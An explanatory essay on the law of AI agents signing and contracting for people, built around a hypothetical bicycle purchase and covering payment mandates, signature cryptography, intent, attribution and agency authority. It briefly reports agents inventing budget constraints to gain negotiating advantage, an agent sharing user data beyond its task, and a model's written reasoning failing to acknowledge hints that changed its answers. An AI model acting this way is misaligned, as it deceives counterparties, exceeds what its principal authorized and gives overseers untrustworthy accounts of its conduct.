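# Whether a person can authorize an AI agent's signature without inspecting it

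## What it means for an AI agent to sign

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to act for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents now place orders, accept terms of sale and sign payment records. Principals usually signed paper documents themselves, and those who had someone else sign at least chose a human who could read. An AI agent may sign while its principal is asleep.

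Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy her a folding bicycle for no more than $350. Her phone shows her the limits of the task, and she approves them with a fingerprint. Four hours later, while she is at work, the agent chooses a shop and accepts its terms, which include a 20 percent charge for returns. The agent then signs a record of the payment with its own secret key. No person has seen the terms or the record. When the bicycle arrives, she wants to return it, and the shop insists on the charge. Did she authorize the signature?

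The bicycle purchase is invented, but it follows a procedure in the *Flow Examples* for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google developed for purchases by agents. In AP2's "human not present" flow, the user approves a set of constraints and leaves, and the agent later assembles a cart and signs for it. Existing payment systems assume that a person is there to click "buy". Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, describes the change as one of timing, because the user may consent in advance and the purchase may follow when nobody is watching.

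*AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reported in October that personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots had brought a mass of consumers to such purchases sooner than payment companies expected. Mastercard's tool for these agents, Agent Pay, handles parking tickets as well as shopping.

### What signatures are for

*Promoting confidence in electronic commerce* (2009), from the United Nations trade law body UNCITRAL, lists three main functions of a signature. It identifies the signer, gives certainty that the signer personally took part, and connects the signer with the document's content. The American Bar Association's *Digital Signature Tutorial* adds a ceremonial function, since signing draws the signer's attention to the act's legal weight and so helps prevent "inconsiderate engagements". Mason (2021), in *Electronic Evidence and Electronic Signatures*,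 finds that this formality also benefits the recipient, who can assume that the signer gave the document full attention. For present purposes, these functions can be summarized as identifying the signer, showing assent, fixing the content and making the signer pause.

Of the functions a signature serves, fixing the content of the record is the one best preserved when software signs. Someone can swap a page in a paper contract or add a zero to a figure without changing the ink signature at the bottom. A digital signature is a value computed from the record with a secret key, and it stops matching the record if a single character changes. This is true whether a person or a program started the computation.

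An agent's signature can also identify a person, but only indirectly. Handwriting comes from a particular body, as Mason points out, whereas cryptographic systems tie a signature to a person only through software and procedures. If the agent signs with its own key, the signature identifies the agent at most. To connect the agent to the woman with the bicycle, someone needs an earlier record in which she named that key as one that could act for her. UNCITRAL observes that a handwritten signature does not fully demonstrate identity or authority either, that the recipient often has no specimen to compare it with, and that businesses handling documents in bulk sometimes do not compare signatures at all.

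Assent is harder to establish. Mason writes that even in ordinary electronic signing, the person signs nothing physically but "causes software to sign", and he cites research by Eileen Chou that this suggests a weaker sense of the signer's involvement. An agent further removes the person from the act of signing. The woman assented that morning to a folding bicycle and a price ceiling, but the signature alone cannot show whether her assent covered a return charge she had never heard of.

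When an agent signs, nobody is there to pause over the terms. The principal can pause earlier, when she approves the agent's limits, but then she is considering the limits and not the shop's terms. The tension between automation and ceremony predates AI agents. The *Digital Signature Tutorial* recommends digital signatures partly because software can make and check them almost automatically, with people needed only for unusual cases. It also recommends them because the signer must supply a private key and start the software, an act that could serve as a ceremony. Both are advantages, but the more a system automates signing, the less signing serves as a ceremony. If the shop knows it is dealing with an agent, it also has no reason to suppose that anyone gave the terms full attention.

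### Three arrangements for signing

When an agent signs, how much of the assent and the pause remains depends on what the principal did beforehand. Most current practice follows one of three arrangements.

In the first, the person approves the final record. The agent fills the cart, and the shop prepares a checkout. The finished purchase then appears on a trusted display, a screen designed to show exactly the data about to be signed. The software behind the display produces the signature only after the person confirms the purchase, perhaps with a fingerprint. AP2 calls this flow "human present". It comes closest to signing on paper, although in one version of the protocol the key belongs to the company that provides the agent, not the person.

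In the bicycle case, the woman approves limits and the agent signs within them. She confirmed a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable record of what she allowed the agent to do. The agent later signs a second record for a particular purchase, and the shop checks that the purchase fits the limits. If the shop can't tell whether it does, AP2 lets the shop send back an error that returns the decision to the woman, who must then approve the final record herself.

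A single spending limit can cover purchases from several sellers. Roberts describes a Mastercard video in which the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 to build and run an advertising campaign. The budget pays for social media space, images, music and a script. The agent may deal with half a dozen sellers, each of which may have its own terms.

In the remaining and crudest arrangement, the person hands over an account or a key with no recorded limits. Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Scoop* in October that large American banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts, generally with the customer's permission and login details. Most banks' guidelines forbid this. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) quotes Mills as saying that in many cases customers had given a username or password to an agent that the bank had not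 vetted. Several banks have begun to block or restrict such agents, and most allow, or are moving towards allowing, agents to view accounts but not act in them.

A customer who gives an agent a password may well have given it careful instructions too, but the bank has no record of them. According to Mills's sources, many banks generally cannot tell whether a user is directing an agent's activity, and one executive said their bank struggles to distinguish an agent with a customer's authority from one that has gained access without it. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. To a bank, a login by a customer can look much like a login by an agent, whether or not the agent is following the customer's instructions.

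### Hash, key pair and verification

When an agent signs with a key, the strength of the evidence depends partly on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whether the record is a one-line receipt or a novel. Changing the price in the receipt from $340 to $341 produces a very different value, and the chance that two different records share a value is negligible.

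The signer also needs a key pair, which is two mathematically related numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret, uses it to make signatures, and gives the public key to anyone who wants to check them. In a sound system, nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

A simplified example with small numbers shows how the RSA method works. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the payment record is 4. To sign, the software raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To verify the signature, the shop's software raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. It then hashes the record it received. If that hash is also 4, the signature is valid. If someone has altered the record so that its hash is 5, the check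 fails because the signature still yields 4. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so a real key replaces 33 with a number that typically has more than 600 digits.

According to the *Digital Signature Tutorial*, a successful signature check shows that the private key matching the public key made the signature, and that the record has not changed since. The check does not identify a person, because a key pair is, in the tutorial's words, "simply a pair of numbers" with no intrinsic link to anyone. People have to supply that link, usually through a certification authority, an organisation that checks who holds a key and issues a signed certificate confirming it. The certificate shows at best who holds the key, not what the holder read before signing.

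In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (2000), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier corrected his own earlier explanations of digital signatures. He had digitally signed thousands of documents but had never done the exponentiation himself. "I am not signing anything; my computer is", he wrote, and no mathematics could close the gap between him and the machine. Schneier had in mind a person sitting in front of a computer. The gap is much wider when an agent signs hours later with its own key, even though the arithmetic is just as sound.

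Verification also doesn't establish anything outside the signed record. In the bicycle case, the agent accepted the shop's terms, perhaps by clicking a box, and applied a key to a payment record. People might loosely call either act signing. The law can treat a click or a typed name as a signature, even without cryptography, if it was made with the right intention. But a valid digital signature on the payment record is evidence about the return charge only if the record includes the terms or a hash of them. If the shop produces the payment record as proof that the woman accepted the charge, the signature may not cover the terms that impose it.

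### Three meanings of "authorize"

Much of the disagreement about agents' signatures comes from the word "authorize", which can mean at least three things. It can mean that the signature legally binds the principal. It can mean that a shop, bank or judge who was not present can establish from the records what the principal allowed. Or it can mean that the principal knew what she was agreeing to.

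A signature could be binding and easy to prove without being informed long before there were AI agents. Mason recounts the English case of *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). Miss L'Estrange, who ran a café, signed an order form for a cigarette machine. The form was on brown paper, and a clause in very small print excluded every warranty that the form did not state. The machine did not work. She won in the county court but lost on appeal, because she had signed and nobody had misled her into signing. It made no difference that she had not read the form.

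When a customer gives an agent their bank password, the authorization can be informed but impossible for the bank to prove from anything it holds. The customer may know exactly which bill the agent is about to pay and want it paid, but the bank can't establish either fact.

Proof that a key was used also doesn't always prove authority, because an agent can hold a valid credential without being authorized to make a specific request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may do what it requests, in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human principal, confine it to what that person delegated and contest it afterwards. In their review of 89 sources, they found few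 documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

Payment protocol designers are working mainly on proof. The AP2 specification covers the use of mandates as evidence in a dispute. Kaushik goes further, writing that signed records of this kind can give verifiable evidence of "what the user actually approved". Verification alone doesn't support that claim. The records can show which limits were signed, but whether the user saw and understood those limits depends on the screen and on the user.

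The shop can probably prove that the woman with the bicycle approved a ceiling of $350 and that the agent stayed under it. She was informed about the price but not about the return charge. Whether she owes that charge is a separate question, which depends on what intention the law requires and whether it treats the agent's act as hers.

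## Did the person intend to sign?

Two American statutes cover most electronic signatures, and both define a signature partly by the signer's intention. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. Its section 2(8) defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process, linked to a record, that someone has "executed or adopted" with "the intent to sign the record". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has nearly the same definition, at 15 USC 7006(5).

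The person must intend to sign. Neither definition mentions reading, understanding or liking the record. Someone who scrolls past forty pages and clicks "I agree" has signed, because she meant the click to commit her. The official comment to UETA describes the essential intent as one "to do a legally significant act" and gives clicking "I agree" as an example.

The requirement still excludes a voice on an answering machine or a name at the foot of an email unless the person meant it as a signature. The drafters note that a person may also use a private key "solely as an access device with no intention to sign". An agent might use one key both to log in to a shop and to sign a payment record, so the shop can't prove that anyone intended to sign just by proving that the key was used.

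In the bicycle purchase, three acts might count as a signature: the woman's fingerprint on the limits, the agent's click on the shop's terms, and the agent's use of its key on the payment record. The fingerprint easily meets the definition. The agent's two acts are harder to fit, because both statutes limit "person" to individuals, companies, public bodies and other legal or commercial entities. An AI agent is none of these, so the intention to sign has to be the woman's.

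The shop's best argument is that she "adopted" in advance whatever click or key the agent would later use. But the intent must be to sign "the record", and the agent had not yet chosen a shop when she touched her phone that morning. Neither definition settles whether a person can intend to sign a record that she cannot yet identify.

The shop may not need a signature. Most states require a signed writing for a sale of goods only when the price is $500 or more, and her limit was $350. The shop still has to show that she assented to the purchase, which raises the same problem without the statutory wording.

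### Intention from using a machine

UETA allows programs to form contracts that no human has reviewed. The official comment to section 14 says these contracts are still intended, because "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

The drafters had simple machines in mind. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer sends a supplier an order whenever incoming data falls within preset parameters. Nobody looks at the order, but somebody at the carmaker chose the parameters and so decided in advance which orders the computer should send.

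The woman with the bicycle did no programming. One company trained the language model, and another may have built the agent around it. She gave an instruction and approved a price ceiling, so any intention to sign could come only from her use of the agent.

The drafters foresaw this kind of change. They wrote that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. An AI agent therefore very probably falls within the definition, but that does not settle whether its user intends what it does. In the comment, the drafters assumed that a program only follows its preset instructions, and they did not explain where the intention would come from once programs could act autonomously.

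According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, a memorandum submitted to UETA's drafters proposed treating a program's operations as its user's acts, while keeping a defence for "unpredictable operation". UETA contains no general defence of that kind, though it leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the best-known court decision on the intentions behind a program, concerned predictable software. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market rate, and the losing side pleaded mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's knowledge to decide the claim. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* (2026), the contracts scholar Hoffman calls the case relatively easy because the program was deterministic, so the same inputs always gave the same output. No programmer decided how a language model would respond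 to a particular shop's terms, so there is no equivalent state of mind to examine.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that users may be able to predict that their agents will reach a deal, but not what the deal will contain. Two AI agents negotiated a software licence in 100 simulated sessions, without a template. One was to keep the cost down, keep the terms flexible and obtain the source code. The other was to maximise revenue, protect the seller's intellectual property and ensure compliance. Every session ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted exchanges. But the agents produced provisions that nobody had specified, and they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints to gain an advantage.

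Gervais and Nay conclude that unpredictability does not free the principal. They reason that human agents surprise their principals too, and that the intention lies in the decision to deploy the system for that type of transaction. English commentary is more hesitant. In *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, the law firm Browne Jacobson says that responsibility for older automated ordering clearly rests with whoever set the parameters, whereas AI agents may produce results no human anticipated. It adds that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, acknowledged this difference in 2021. An essay from the University of Ottawa goes much further, arguing that people who use such systems are not "offerors" in any known sense, because they do not know when the system will make an offer or on what terms, and cannot easily step in once it has begun.

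The Ottawa objection is strongest against agents that write their own terms, as those in the licensing experiment did. A shopping agent can usually only accept the shop's fixed terms or go elsewhere. The woman knew that her agent would buy a bicycle, and anyone who has shopped online knows that purchases come with terms. Under the 1999 comment, it is not much of a stretch to say that she intended to buy on some shop's ordinary terms. The comment cannot establish that she intended to accept the 20 percent return charge, but the law does not require that intention from a human who signs without reading either.

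Using an agent is weaker evidence of a person's intent when the agent does a different kind of thing from what she asked. TinyFish describes a 2026 study in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also agreed to share the user's data for personalised advertising, because it concluded that this was necessary. Using the agent is good evidence that the person intended to subscribe, but poor evidence that she intended to share her data.

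### The duty to read

Contract law usually judges intention by how a person's words and conduct would look to a reasonable observer, an approach called the objective theory of assent. The standard American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954). Zehmer had been drinking when he wrote an agreement on the back of a restaurant bill to sell his farm for $50,000, and he later insisted that it was a joke. Virginia's highest court enforced the sale because nothing he showed the buyer at the time suggested he was joking.

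Hoffman points out that under *Lucy* the person enforcing the promise must also have believed it was serious, which limits the theory. A shop whose software recognises the buyer as an AI agent can hardly claim it believed a human studied the terms. But it can believe that a human wanted the bicycle and was willing to accept terms to get it, and that may be all the theory requires.

English law reaches the same result with a simpler rule. Miss L'Estrange, the café owner with the faulty cigarette machine, lost because she had signed. Lord Justice Scrutton held that, without fraud or misrepresentation, it was "wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". The High Court of Australia gave a fuller reason in *Toll v Alphapharm* (2004), explaining that people who sign a document convey to the other side that they have either read and approved it or are willing to take the chance of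 being bound by it.

Lawyers call this the duty to read, but it means only that not reading is no excuse. Nobody can sue a person for failing to read. Cohen (2026), in *The Objective Theory of Contract and the Role of Fault*, explains the duty as a judgment about fault: where the law relies on a writing, it presumes that a party who did not read the other side's document is more to blame than the party who wrote it.

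If the agent's click counts as the woman's signature, she owes the return charge under these rules. She took a risk when she sent software to accept terms for her. In one respect she looks more at fault than Miss L'Estrange, since her agent could have read the terms in seconds and she could have told it to avoid return fees.

On the other hand, Miss L'Estrange had the brown paper in front of her. The law firm FBT Gibbons, in *Contracting by Agent*, observes that courts usually uphold standard online terms because the user had a chance to review them and went ahead anyway. It describes a user whose agent went through the checkout as "structurally absent from the interface". The firm thinks this strengthens an argument of unconscionability, the doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, but it expects courts to remain reluctant because a term is no more one-sided when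 a machine accepts it. Most American courts look for both an unfair process and an unfair term, and a 20 percent return charge is probably not harsh enough.

### Limits on the rule

The Court of Appeal applied Scrutton's exception for misrepresentation in *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951). A customer asked why she had to sign a receipt for her wedding dress, and the shop assistant told her that it excluded liability for damage to the beads and sequins. In fact it excluded liability for any damage. The dress came back stained, and the court did not let the cleaners rely on the clause. A seller that tells an agent returns are free but puts a return charge in the terms should have the same difficulty relying on the charge, even if no person saw the false statement.

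Without a misrepresentation by the other side, a signer must rely on a much narrower plea, *non est factum*, Latin for "it is not my deed". The leading case is *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970). Mrs Gallie, a 78-year-old widow, had broken her glasses when a man named Lee gave her a document to sign. He told her that it gave her house to her nephew, but it transferred the house to Lee, who then mortgaged it to the building society. The House of Lords held that the plea succeeds only if the document was radically different from what the signer believed it to be and the signer took reasonable care. Mrs Gallie's plea failed because she had meant to part with the house so that her nephew could raise money on it, and the document she signed did transfer the house.

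The bicycle buyer has no case by that standard, because a purchase with a return charge is still the purchase she asked for. Her plea would be more plausible if the agent had signed her up for a loan, but she would then have to show that she was careful in letting it sign unsupervised. The plea is also designed for signers who were mistaken about a document they had in front of them. Someone who never saw the document will do better to argue that the signature was not theirs.

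Signing a document in blank is closer to authorizing an agent, because the signer knows that somebody else will supply the contents. In *United Dominions Trust v Western* (1976), a car buyer signed a finance company's form and left the dealer to fill in the figures, and the dealer entered figures the buyer had not agreed to. The Court of Appeal held that the form bound the buyer, because a person who signs in blank must show the same care as one who signs without reading.

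A mandate resembles a form with most of the spaces empty. The woman filled in the type of goods and the maximum price and left the rest to software, and *Western* suggests that she bears the risk of a bad entry. But the finance company in *Western* received a form that looked complete and didn't show what the buyer had agreed with the dealer. A shop that receives the mandate can read the limits for itself, so it deserves little sympathy if it accepts an entry outside them.

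The English *Mercury Tax* case (2008) points the other way. Clients of a tax adviser signed drafts of the documents for a tax scheme, and somebody later attached the signature pages to final versions that differed from the drafts. Mr Justice Underhill was hearing a challenge to search warrants, not a contract claim, but he did not accept that a signature could be moved in this way. The parties had treated signing as essential to the documents, and they had not signed the final versions. His reasoning was firmest for deeds, where the statute ties the signature to the particular document.

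Nobody can move a digital signature like that, because it stops matching when the record changes, but the evidence around it can still be misused. If a shop used the woman's fingerprint approval to prove that she had accepted its terms, it would in effect be moving a signature page, because she approved a record containing a product and a price. *Mercury Tax* supports her well against that shop, but less well against one that relies on the agent's own click on the final terms. English law generally lets one person authorise another to sign an ordinary contract, so that dispute would depend on what authority she gave the agent.

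### Terms that nobody has seen

In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter of the American sales code, proposed a middle position between treating a signature as accepting everything in a document and treating it as accepting only what the signer knew about. He argued that customers who sign a printed form specifically assent only to the few terms they bargained over, which he called the "dickered" terms, and to the broad type of transaction. They also give a "blanket assent" to "any not unreasonable or indecent terms the seller may have on his form", provided that those terms do not undercut the bargain.

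His account fits an agent's purchase well. The limits that the woman approved correspond to the dickered terms, buying a bicycle is the type of transaction, and the shop's conditions are the form she never read. The limits are the part of the deal she thought about, although she did not bargain over them with the shop.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American contract law, turns a similar idea into a rule. Under section 211, a person who signs a standard form generally adopts all of it, whether or not she knows what it contains. But under subsection (3), if the other party has reason to believe that she would not have signed had she known about a particular term, "the term is not part of the agreement".

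The test depends on what the seller had reason to believe, not on what the buyer privately wanted. Under the commentary to section 211, a court may infer that the seller had such reason if the term is bizarre or oppressive, removes the substance of something the parties expressly agreed to, or defeats the main purpose of the deal. The inference is stronger if the signer never had an opportunity to read the term, which is the case in nearly every purchase an agent makes while its principal is away.

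Suppose the bicycle cost $340, so returning it would cost the woman $68. Return charges are common enough that a shop has little reason to think a buyer would refuse to buy because of one, so the charge probably remains part of the contract under section 211(3), even though she had no chance to read it. Now suppose the terms also enrolled her in a maintenance plan at $30 a month. After one month she would have paid $370, more than the ceiling she approved. If the shop had seen the ceiling, it had strong reason to believe she would refuse the plan. The same would be true of the return charge if her mandate had said "free returns only" and the agent had told the shop.

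A limit recorded in a mandate can protect the principal by restricting what the agent may do. It can also protect them by letting the seller see what they would not accept, but only if the seller receives the mandate.

Llewellyn's idea of blanket assent made allowances for people, who cannot sensibly read every form. Because an agent can, a seller might fairly argue that a buyer who uses one should lose that allowance. But section 211(3) does not depend on why a term went unread. If the seller has reason to believe that the buyer would reject a term, it cannot rely on her software's failure to reject it.

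Section 211(3) has limited practical effect. A Restatement does not bind a court until that court adopts it, and the exception has succeeded mostly in insurance disputes, especially in Arizona. Elsewhere, a buyer will more likely need to rely on unconscionability or consumer law.

### Can an agent's output carry assent?

Everything so far rests on the assumption that an agent's click can express somebody's agreement. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, doubts that assumption in its simplest form. He argues that if outward signs are all that matter, two language models that exchange the right words have made a contract. He finds this absurd, and concludes that the objective theory is a rule about evidence rather than an account of what contracts are. In his view, courts look at outward signs because they are the best available guide to what people really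 agreed.

Toomey has two reasons for refusing to enforce such an exchange. First, it is not clear that words "agreed upon" by things without mental states mean anything. According to Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* (2026), he compares them to clouds that happen to spell out a sentence. Second, even if the words did mean something, he sees no point in enforcing output that is "entirely disconnected from subjective intent", since he thinks every good justification for contract law depends on what people have in mind.

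Hoffman agrees with much of this in theory but thinks it misses the cases courts will actually see. He first replies that UETA places the intention with the people who deploy the machine, and that arguing against enforcing such contracts amounts to claiming that 49 state legislatures were wrong. Toomey regards that attribution as a fiction that needs its own justification. Hoffman answers that the fiction is useful because it identifies which human is responsible for an automated transaction.

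Hoffman also objects that real agents are connected to people. In one of his examples, a company's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the company cover its suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff take delivery and pay the invoices as usual. No human at the company agreed to the clause, but the suppliers have shipped goods in reliance on the orders. He argues that if "my agent did it, not me" were a complete defence, companies would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what the agents did.

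According to Hoffman, Toomey accepts that two people can agree to be bound by whatever a language model produces, in which case the law enforces their agreement and not the model's. This answer works for two companies that sign a contract about how their agents will trade, but it doesn't obviously work for the woman with the bicycle, who had made no agreement with the shop before her agent visited it.

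His evidentiary reading could still help her. If outward signs matter because they help show what she agreed to, the record of her limits is much better evidence than a click that software made four hours later. The record shows that she agreed to a folding bicycle and a price, but it shows nothing about returns. A court that took this view seriously would find a contract and then scrutinize each unusual term, which is close to what section 211(3) does, though for a different reason.

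Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, share Toomey's premise that present AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do. But they worry about the opposite result, that people who use AI might escape liability where it depends on intention. They propose applying objective standards of conduct and keeping the focus on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the systems.

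Much of their argument concerns harms such as copyright infringement, where a legislature or court could replace an intention test with a test of reasonable care. The test for a signature is harder to change, because intent to sign is part of the statutory definition. But a court can still use an objective standard to find that intent, by looking at what the woman did when she set up the agent, approved the limits and let it run, and asking what a reasonable shop would conclude from that. The agent's lack of intentions then matters very little, since nobody was relying on it to have any.

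The opposing camps disagree less on this point than they seem to. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tentatively suggests that "intent migrates upstream", so that the principal's instructions become the operative expression of what she wanted. This leaves a practical problem of evidence, because instructions are short and disputes arise over what they omit.

The agent's own explanation is unlikely to show what the person intended. Hoffman distinguishes a record of what an agent was told and did, which existing tools can largely provide, from a trustworthy account of why it did it. He cites 2025 research by the AI company Anthropic in which the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given hints that demonstrably changed its answers, but acknowledged them in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. An agent asked months later why it accepted a return charge composes a new answer, which is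 poor evidence of what its principal wanted.

Hoffman thinks existing theory handles the remaining case worst, in which a person authorised the agent but not the transaction. The woman intended to sign her limits, and she probably intended some purchase to follow on ordinary terms. To hold her to the agent's click, the shop also has to show that the click was legally her act.

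## Is the signature the person's act?

Attribution is the legal finding that a signature or record was a particular person's act. To collect its return charge, a bicycle shop needs that finding as well as proof of intent, because a person can intend to buy a bicycle without being the one who accepted the shop's terms. Someone else may have got into her account, or her software may have gone beyond what she asked for.

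Under section 9 of UETA, a signature "is attributable to a person if it was the act of the person". Whoever relies on the signature may prove this "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure, such as a password or encryption, reliably identified the person. The rule sounds circular, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws conceded in its official comment that it "may appear to state the obvious". The drafters included it so that nobody would attribute a signature to a machine instead of the person using it.

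In their examples, a purchase order is the buyer's act if she types her name on it, if an employee types her name with her authority, or if her computer issues it automatically when stock data falls within preset limits. An AI agent has to work out what a loose instruction means, as the employee does, but like the computer it has no legal standing of its own.

The drafters treated every electronic agent as a tool. They reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". The classification matters because an employer is responsible for an employee's contracts only if the employer authorized them or appeared to, and the user of a tool cannot invoke that limit.

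Section 14 lets programs form contracts that no human has reviewed. It covers the bicycle purchase, since the shop's checkout is also a program, so the woman can't escape the contract just because nobody looked at it. But section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, and under section 9(b) the effect of a signature attributed to someone also depends on the surrounding circumstances. A court could therefore find that the agent's click was the woman's act and still refuse to enforce an outlandish term.

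Under the equivalent federal rule, in the E-SIGN Act at 15 USC 7001(h), nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define "legally attributable", and the UETA drafters also left attribution largely to other law, apart from their comments about tools. For an AI agent, that other law is mostly the law of agency, which courts developed for human representatives.

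### Terms that a person could have reviewed

Some legislatures have been stricter about contracts that nobody reads. Under Zambia's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2009, a party who dealt with an electronic agent was not bound by the terms unless they were "capable of being reviewed by a natural person representing that party" before the agreement was formed. Zambia replaced the Act in 2021, but South Africa has an almost identical rule in section 20 of its own Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002. Under the South African Act, a party who uses an electronic agent is also presumed to accept the resulting terms, whether or not she reviewed them, but this presumption is subject to the rule that she must have been able to review them.

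The review rule most obviously protects a human customer on an automated website, who should be able to find the terms before clicking. The woman with the bicycle uses one program to deal with another. She has a good argument that the rule protects her too, because the South African presumption against users of electronic agents is expressly subject to that rule.

To be "capable of being reviewed," the terms had to exist before the contract in a form that a person could read, but no one had to actually review them. The agent's reading would not count, because the reviewer must be a natural person.

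How much more the rule requires depends on how strictly a court reads it. Suppose the agent accepts the shop's terms eight seconds after choosing the shop. On a loose reading, the terms satisfy the rule if they were on a public web page, where anyone acting for the woman could have opened them. On a strict reading they don't, because nobody acting for her knew which shop's terms to look at until it was too late. An agent could satisfy the strict reading only by sending her the terms and waiting long enough for her to look at them. She would have to be reachable, and she would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

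The loose reading fits the wording better, because the wording requires the terms to be capable of review. A court also seems unlikely to help a user who told her agent never to disturb her and then complained that she had no chance to read the terms. But even the loose reading would rule out some contracts that section 14 of UETA allows. In the software licence experiment by Gervais and Nay, two agents wrote the provisions. If such agents agree on a clause and accept it at the same moment, no person could have reviewed it beforehand, so the principals would need to see the final draft.

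UETA has a weaker safeguard in section 8(c). If a seller prevents the recipient of an electronic record from storing or printing it, the seller cannot enforce the record against that recipient. A shop that shows its terms to an agent in a form the agent cannot save therefore risks being unable to enforce them. The rule gives the woman a chance to read the terms after the purchase, when she can prepare for a dispute but can no longer refuse the deal.

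### Proving whose act it was

Attribution can fail for lack of evidence, even when the technology was probably sound. In *Ruiz v Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), a California car dealer wanted to send an employee's wage claim to arbitration and produced an agreement to arbitrate with an electronic signature in his name. Ruiz did not remember signing it. The dealer's business manager declared that he had, and that employees used a unique login and password to sign such forms. The California Court of Appeal applied the state's version of section 9 and found this inadequate, though it thought the burden of proof was not great. The manager had not explained how she knew that the signature was Ruiz's act, for instance by showing that nobody could have placed his name there without his login and password.

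The outcome was similar in *Fabian v Renovate America* (2019), where Rosa Fabian denied signing a contract to finance solar panels. The finance company produced a copy with her electronic signature from DocuSign, a widely used signing service, and a note that identity verification was complete. But it offered no evidence of who had sent her the contract, how her signature came to be on it, or how anyone had verified her identity. The Court of Appeal refused to order arbitration.

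Both companies lost because they put forward a result without explaining the process behind it, not because their signing systems were weak. A shop that relies on an AI agent's signature has a longer process to explain. It would have to show that the agent's key signed the payment record, that the woman had named that key as able to act for her, and that the fingerprint approving her limits was hers. The agent's click on the terms needs separate proof if no key signed it. To connect the click with the payment, the shop would probably rely on its own server logs, and perhaps on those of the company that runs the agent.

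The UETA drafters listed key pairs among the things that can establish whose record it is, and said a security procedure might be needed to answer a claim that a hacker intervened. They added that the strength of a procedure affects only the weight of the evidence. Under section 9, a court can consider any method of signing as evidence of attribution, but no method proves it automatically.

The drafters' approach helps a bank less when its customer has given an agent a password, because the login record alone does not show that the customer agreed. The bank needs other evidence, such as an admission by the customer or a history of similar logins that she accepted.

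### Authority

Even perfect proof that the woman's agent clicked "accept" doesn't establish that it was authorized to do so. In agency law, a representative's contract binds the principal if the representative had actual or apparent authority, or if the principal ratified the contract afterwards.

Actual authority comes from what the principal conveyed, as the representative reasonably understood it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although other carriers would have charged $100 or $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the expensive service, since the boss had set a goal and a deadline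 but no method.

By the same reasoning, authority to buy a bicycle online very likely includes authority to accept a shop's ordinary terms, because nobody can buy one there without accepting them. It would not include authority to buy a maintenance plan that took the price above the woman's limit. But the test depends on what the representative reasonably believed, and it is doubtful that software has beliefs in the legal sense. A court could instead ask how a sensible human assistant would have understood the same instructions.

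Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes that a representative has authority to act, if that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. An agent therefore can't create apparent authority just by telling a shop that it may accept any terms. The limits that the woman approved do count as a statement from her, but a shop that has seen them can't reasonably believe that the agent has authority to exceed them.

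*Williams Group Australia v Crocker* (2016) shows how much a person's own conduct matters in deciding whether an unauthorized signature binds them. A supplier sued Crocker, a company director, on a guarantee that carried his electronic signature. His company used an online service that stored the directors' signatures, and an unknown person had used it to put his signature on the guarantee without his authority. Crocker had never changed his account's original password. The New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the guarantee did not bind him, because he had never told the supplier that anyone else could sign for him, and leaving the password unchanged did not amount to saying so.

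Crocker's case would help the woman if a thief took over her agent and used it to buy things. It helps her much less if the agent itself makes a poor choice, because she selected it, gave it a task and let it approach shops on her behalf.

The supplier also failed to show that Crocker had ratified the guarantee, since he did not know about it. Ratification means accepting an unauthorized act afterward, and it generally requires knowledge of the important facts. The principal must ratify the whole transaction or none of it. If the woman learns of the return charge and keeps riding the bicycle, she has probably ratified the purchase, including the charge, but she has not ratified it if she objects at once and offers the bicycle back.

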